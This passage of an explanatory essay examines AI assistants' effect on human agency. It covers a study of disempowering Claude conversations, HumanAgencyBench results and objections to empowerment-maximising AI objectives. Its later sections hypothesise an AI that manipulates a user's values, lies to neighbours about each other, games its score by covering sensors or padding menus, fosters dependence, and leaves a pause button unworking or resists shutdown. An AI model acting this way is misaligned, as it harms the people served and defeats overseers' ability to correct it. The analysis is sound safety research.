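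These rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a conversation as a match when people rate it mild and the model rates it moderate.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics, so it does not simply reflect users rating personal advice more generously than code.

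Conversations received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when they contained signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, for example to a partner or relative, and came back to say that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average.

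A company could therefore learn something by asking people for their opinion after they have acted on the advice. This would not help with people who still hold the false belief, because they don't know that anything has gone wrong. A bliss device that changes Mara's opinions as well as her wishes presents the same difficulty.

One could also defend the users' ratings against the researchers. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to let an assistant do it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not always disempowering, and they say the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. The users' own regrets are some evidence against this, but a person may regret a message because it led to a break-up, not because it failed to express her values. People who give ratings may also differ from other users, and they rated whole conversations without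 seeing what a more cautious assistant would have said.

Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make assistants more disempowering. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, whereas training directly on thumbs-up ratings might increase it.

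Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic, which also supplied the data and the models that classified it. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address, and it has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude.

Judging whether people are better off would require following them for longer. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025). Neither group found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing, although Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice.

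### Testing assistants for support of human agency

Another approach is to test the assistant's behaviour directly and ignore what users think of it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in the world. It covers six ways an assistant might support agency, with 500 test messages for each, written by a language model. The table gives the average scores of 25 models.

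| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Faces a choice between an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
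| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to become, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scores each reply by starting at 10 and taking off points for listed faults, with a minimum score of zero. On the learning test, for example, a reply loses 7 points for giving the final answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

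No developer's models scored highest on every measure. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and averaged 59.5 per cent for deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for Meta's. A typical reply to someone facing a major decision expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do.

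Newer models did better on some measures but not on others. The most recent ones in the comparison, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62 to 81 per cent for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10 per cent. But the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, and the Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the assistants people use now.

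The scores also depend on the researchers' view of what supports agency, which other people may not share. A woman who asks whether to leave her job may want a frank opinion, and she can still ignore it. When 468 people rated a sample of 900 replies, they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The language model agreed more closely with the average human score, at 0.58, but consistent scores can still reflect a debatable standard. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and advise developers against trying to maximise its score.

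Sturgeon and colleagues mention Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment as one reason to encourage learning, but they don't calculate it, and the two approaches can give different results. If a man asks an assistant to be his girlfriend and it agrees, a count of his options goes up, but their benchmark deducts points because he may become dependent on the assistant. The two approaches are closer on who should make decisions. The benchmark rewards an assistant for leaving major decisions to the user, and Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, which most of its 18 testers preferred, left the less predictable ones to the programmer.

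## How an optimiser could raise the measure and fail the person

Sturgeon and colleagues' advice not to maximise the score on their benchmark suits most measures, because a measure that tracks something well often stops tracking it once somebody tries hard to raise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Jacob Cannell thinks there is an exception. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that an AI could safely maximise people's long-term empowerment without a detailed model of what they value. (Cannell was also the defender of empowerment in the debate about the woman who wants to die after 500 years.)

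Cannell starts from the observation that most long-term goals call for the same means. A woman who wants to cure a disease and a man who wants to found a monastery will both do better with knowledge, money, health and influence. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, and it usually worries them because it suggests that an AI with almost any goal would seek power for itself. Cannell wants to build an AI that plans in the same way but seeks power for people. He argues that the further ahead the AI looks, the more closely the best plan for a person's power matches the best plan for her own goals, whatever they are. If the match is close enough, the AI cannot raise the measure of her power without also serving her goals.

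### Saving for ever

Charlie Steiner objected, in a comment on Cannell's post, that such an AI would oppose people using their power, because doing so would use some of it up. Suppose Mara has £800 and every £100 keeps one option open, so she has eight options, or 3 bits. A week away with her sister would cost £400 and leave her with four options, or 2 bits, from then on. If the AI adds up her empowerment over all future periods with a discount factor of 0.95, the holiday lowers the total by 19 bits. The score doesn't count the holiday itself, so the AI would object whether she wanted to go now, next year or at 80.

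The AI would score even higher if Mara stopped wanting holidays. Steiner argues that an AI that maximised a person's power would try to turn her into someone who wanted power for its own sake, whether she began as an ordinary human or a sadist. He compares people's changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but a great many rivers reach the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source.

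Steven Byrnes raised a similar worry. He could not see how the formula would distinguish helping someone from brainwashing her. If an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to her on Tuesday, it has helped her. If it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, she will also have more resources from Tuesday onwards.

Cannell accepts that his AI would favour saving over spending, and suggests giving it the same discount rate as the people it serves. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the holiday lowers Mara's score by 1 bit instead of 19, but her enjoyment of it still adds nothing. A less patient AI would give her more options now and fewer later, and would still have no reason to let her use them up. The change also weakens Cannell's main argument, since plans for power match plans for other goals only when the AI looks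 far ahead. He acknowledges that too much discounting would make the two diverge.

He adds that people who seem to be spending power are often exchanging one kind for another. Dinner with friends costs money but strengthens friendships, and a submarine trip gives a tourist a good story. He admits that this isn't true of an expensive meal eaten alone at home. This explains why the AI would allow some spending, but its reason would be the wrong one. It would rather send Mara to dinner with people who could help her career than with her sister.

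Cannell's best reply is to use empowerment only for the long term and learned human values for the short term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". An AI could probably learn what Mara likes to do at weekends more easily than what she would want in a thousand years. But a designer would have to decide where the short term ends, and how many bits of future power a good week is worth. The learned values would also include pleasure, which would again give the AI some reason to use electrodes, so the designer would need a separate protection against that.

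Cannell replies to the brainwashing objection that an AI more capable than any human could enrich Mara more by earning money for her than by making her a better earner. That seems right about earning, but however much the AI earns, she will have more if she never spends any of it. His post describes using clever words to steer people towards greater power as "fairly low hanging fruit". He also concedes that the AI may have an incentive to make a person as patient as it is.

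Cannell expects the AI to leave most of Mara's character alone, because it has to preserve her identity for her empowerment to mean anything. A critic answered that the AI would treat this as a constraint and change everything about her that the constraint didn't cover. Cannell also expects the values furthest from power-seeking to be the most likely to change anyway over the very long run. Byrnes replied that how those values change matters a great deal, because they determine what people will do with the future once they control it.

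I think the objections succeed against empowerment as the only target. Plans to gain power and plans for other goals share their early steps, but they diverge when it is time to use the power, which is the stage people care about.

### Estimates that nobody corrects

An AI also has to estimate how much power a person has. Byrnes doubts that AI systems will learn a clear enough concept of empowerment from everyday examples. For instance, he says he wouldn't know how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He would rather researchers worked out a formula now and trained the AI on many worked examples of it. Cannell answers that he meant empowerment as a built-in objective, not as a concept for the AI to learn.

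According to Cannell, errors in the formula matter less than they seem to, because a selfish AI would make the same errors about its own power, so any very capable AI must have overcome them. But a selfish AI that overestimates its own power will fail at something and can learn from the failure. If an AI overestimates Mara's power, Mara fails and the AI's score stays high.

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment by what a person perceives, so an AI can raise it by reflecting her actions back at her. Cannell gives the examples of a mirror and, in a text-based world, a command that repeats whatever someone types. Suppose the AI locks Mara in a room with a screen that shows every letter she types. Ten keystrokes can produce 26¹⁰ different results, or about 47 bits, compared with 3 bits for her ordinary day. Cannell proposes measuring her effect on the state of the world instead of on her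 senses. That solves the mirror problem but works less well if the AI gives her a typewriter, because the typed pages are part of the world and a designer would have to specify that they hardly count.

Another commenter imagined an AI that forces a person to stand in front of a box. The box encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different future, so her empowerment is enormous, but she cannot tell which action leads to which future. Goal-attainment power avoids this error, as it did with the robot's unlabelled buttons. If she had to guess among eight buttons that each led to a different future, her goal-attainment power would be −3 bits and her empowerment +3 bits.

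A related error is to count actions that nobody could find. Cannell points out that you could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency right now by typing a short sequence of characters, the owner's secret key. A formula that takes the maximum over all possible sequences counts that money as already yours. An AI using it could put Mara's savings behind a password she didn't know, and her score would stay the same. Cannell's remedy is to count only actions a person could realistically work out. The AI then needs an accurate model of what Mara knows, but it would score higher if its model overestimated her knowledge.

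### Padded menus and restless people

An AI that counted options could close off all eight of Mara's outcomes and offer her 64 brands of washing powder, which would raise her score from 3 bits to 6. Heitzig and Potham's measure penalises very long menus, but if each brand counted as a separate goal, the AI would still gain by replacing Mara's eight outcomes with 19 brands. In their model, 19 options can be worth about a quarter of a bit more than eight.

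The usual remedy is to give more weight to larger differences between outcomes, as Nehring and Puppe do. A designer would also have to fix the weights and the list of goals before the AI started work. Otherwise the AI could raise the score by splitting one goal into many.

Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, so an assistant could raise it by making their habits less settled. The pianist who plays on 99 evenings out of 100 scores 0.11 bits. If an assistant kept criticising her playing and suggesting other activities until she spent equal time on all eight, she would score 3 bits without gaining any options. A designer could prevent this by scoring her with a model of how she behaved before the assistant arrived, but the model would become outdated as she changed for reasons of her own. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment removes the incentive to unsettle her but is much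 harder to compute.

An assistant could also exploit its reward by restricting its own observations, as Myers and colleagues warn in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Suppose Mara takes an umbrella whenever it rains, which is half the time. An assistant that sees the weather can predict what she will do, so her action carries no extra information and she scores 0 bits. If the assistant covers its weather sensor, it can no longer predict her action, but it can tell afterwards what she did by checking whether the umbrella stand is empty. She now scores 1 bit, although nothing has changed for her. Myers and colleagues say only that designers should take care in such cases. An obvious precaution is to compute the score from sensors that the assistant can't control.

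### Power that lasts only while the AI does

Suppose an AI can either do difficult things for Mara or teach her to do them. If it does them for her, she has 32 options while it works and only two if it breaks down. If it teaches her, she has 16 options while it works and eight if it breaks down. An AI that maximises the base-2 logarithm of her options and assumes it will always be there will do the difficult things for her, because that scores 5 bits and teaching her scores 4.

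Heitzig and Potham suggest including in the AI's model of the world some chance that the AI will stop working. If the AI averaged Mara's bits over the two cases, it would teach her only if that chance was above one in three. Their formula gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so with its settings at 1, the AI would teach her if the chance was above one in 13. The AI's own estimate might be lower than that, so designers may have to set the chance higher than the estimate.

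They also propose a harsher assumption, that the AI might one day start acting at random or even try to minimise people's power. An AI that planned for this would have a reason not to make itself too powerful. They think that without this reason, the AI might gain more power than the people it helps, even by accident. For example, it might do research for those people and produce findings that only it could understand and use.

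Dependence also affects whether people can switch the AI off. In the example with the pause and destroy buttons, where a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot leaves the pause button working if the chance that she presses it at each step is below about one in 11. If she came to rely on the robot so heavily that her power without it was only 50, the same formulas would lower that limit to about one in 100. The robot would therefore be less likely to leave the pause button working for people who depend on it heavily, even though they most need to be able to pause it.

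If the robot planned for its own breakdown, it would try to keep people capable without it, which would help indirectly. It would be safer to require a working off switch, whatever the effect on anyone's power. Cannell thinks an AI's willingness to accept correction is useful only if its goal is wrong. But he expects an AI that seeks power for people and an AI that seeks power for itself to behave alike at first, and says it may be very hard to tell them apart by what they say or do. He suggests testing them in simulated worlds and examining their inner workings. Until such tests are reliable, nobody can know that the goal is right, which is a strong reason to keep the switch.

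### Useful lies

Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might mislead people about one another when the truth would leave them able to do less. Suppose Mara and Ines share a well, which will run dry if both take as much water as they like. Each would take too much if she thought the other wasn't watching. The robot falsely tells each that the other checks the water level every night and will retaliate if it drops. Both hold back, the well lasts, and both can reach more of their goals.

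Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because the robot would produce them only when they increased people's power overall. But Mara now believes her neighbour spies on her, and the two women have lost the chance to agree on fair shares themselves.

As a possible repair, they suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI's model predicts. If Mara thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Ines checks the well, and the AI puts it at 10 per cent, the gap is about 2.5 bits by a standard measure. The AI would then have a reason to share what it knows. It would still lie if lying raised its score by more than the penalty lowered it. And if the AI's model was wrong and Mara was right, the penalty would give it a reason to talk her out of a true belief.

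### Maximising less hard

These repairs deal only with failures that somebody has thought of. Heitzig and Potham say that their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, and that full maximisation might drive those aspects to undesirable states. They therefore propose soft maximisation, in which the robot chooses at random but favours actions with higher scores. The chance of each action is proportional to

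2^(*βQ*),

where *Q* is the action's score in bits and *β* here measures how strongly the robot favours high scores. The table shows how often it would choose each of three plans.

| *β* | Plan scoring 3 bits | Plan scoring 2 bits | Plan scoring 0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.003% |

If the 3-bit plan turns out to depend on an error in the measure, a robot with *β* = 1 will still avoid it 38 per cent of the time. The rule also keeps the robot from neglecting harm in the distant future. Because the scores are logarithms, delaying every plan's consequences by the same time lowers every score by the same amount, so the robot's chance of choosing each plan doesn't change.

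In return, the robot sometimes chooses actions it expects to be worse. Suppose that at every step it could take an irreversible action that scores 10 bits less than its only alternative. With *β* = 1, the chance that it does so is about one in a thousand at each step, and about 62 per cent that it does so at least once in a thousand steps. Raising *β* to 2 reduces the risk at each step to about one in a million, but also makes the robot more likely to exploit any error in the measure.

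Soft maximisation also gives little protection against large errors. If a padded menu scores 10 bits and an unpadded one scores 3, a robot with *β* = 1 is 128 times as likely to choose the padded one. Designers would still need to find the worst errors. A rule that forbids irreversible actions would protect people better than making them unlikely.

### Compared with a happiness target

When an AI maximises happiness, the worst outcome is one that nobody wants to correct. Mara has no complaints in the unlocked bliss device, and an AI that aims to make her content has an incentive to remove any that arise.

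Most of the failures of option measures are milder in this respect. Mara would know what she had lost if the AI replaced her sister and her library with washing powder, and she would know if she couldn't spend her savings or was locked in a room with a screen. The AI would gain nothing by making her content with any of this, and silencing her would usually lower its score, since speaking is one of the things she can do. Designers could therefore find out about the failure. If they could still change the AI's target, they could open the room and release the money, though Mara wouldn't get back the years she had spent waiting.

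Dependence is harder to reverse. Mara could relearn a skill in a few months, but if an AI that ran a country's hospitals and power stations broke down after people had forgotten how to run them, many might die before anyone relearned. False beliefs can also last a long time, because people who hold them don't know they have anything to complain about.

Making people want only power is as bad as wireheading because in both cases the person who would have objected is gone. It may even be worse for the person it is done to. The bliss device at least makes Mara feel wonderful, while someone an AI has taught to gather power and never use it might be anxious all her life.

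Resistance to shutdown is equally dangerous with either target. An AI that maximises happiness also has a reason to protect itself if people would be less happy without it. Even the milder failures, such as leaving Mara to choose between brands of washing powder, become permanent if nobody can switch the AI off or change its target.
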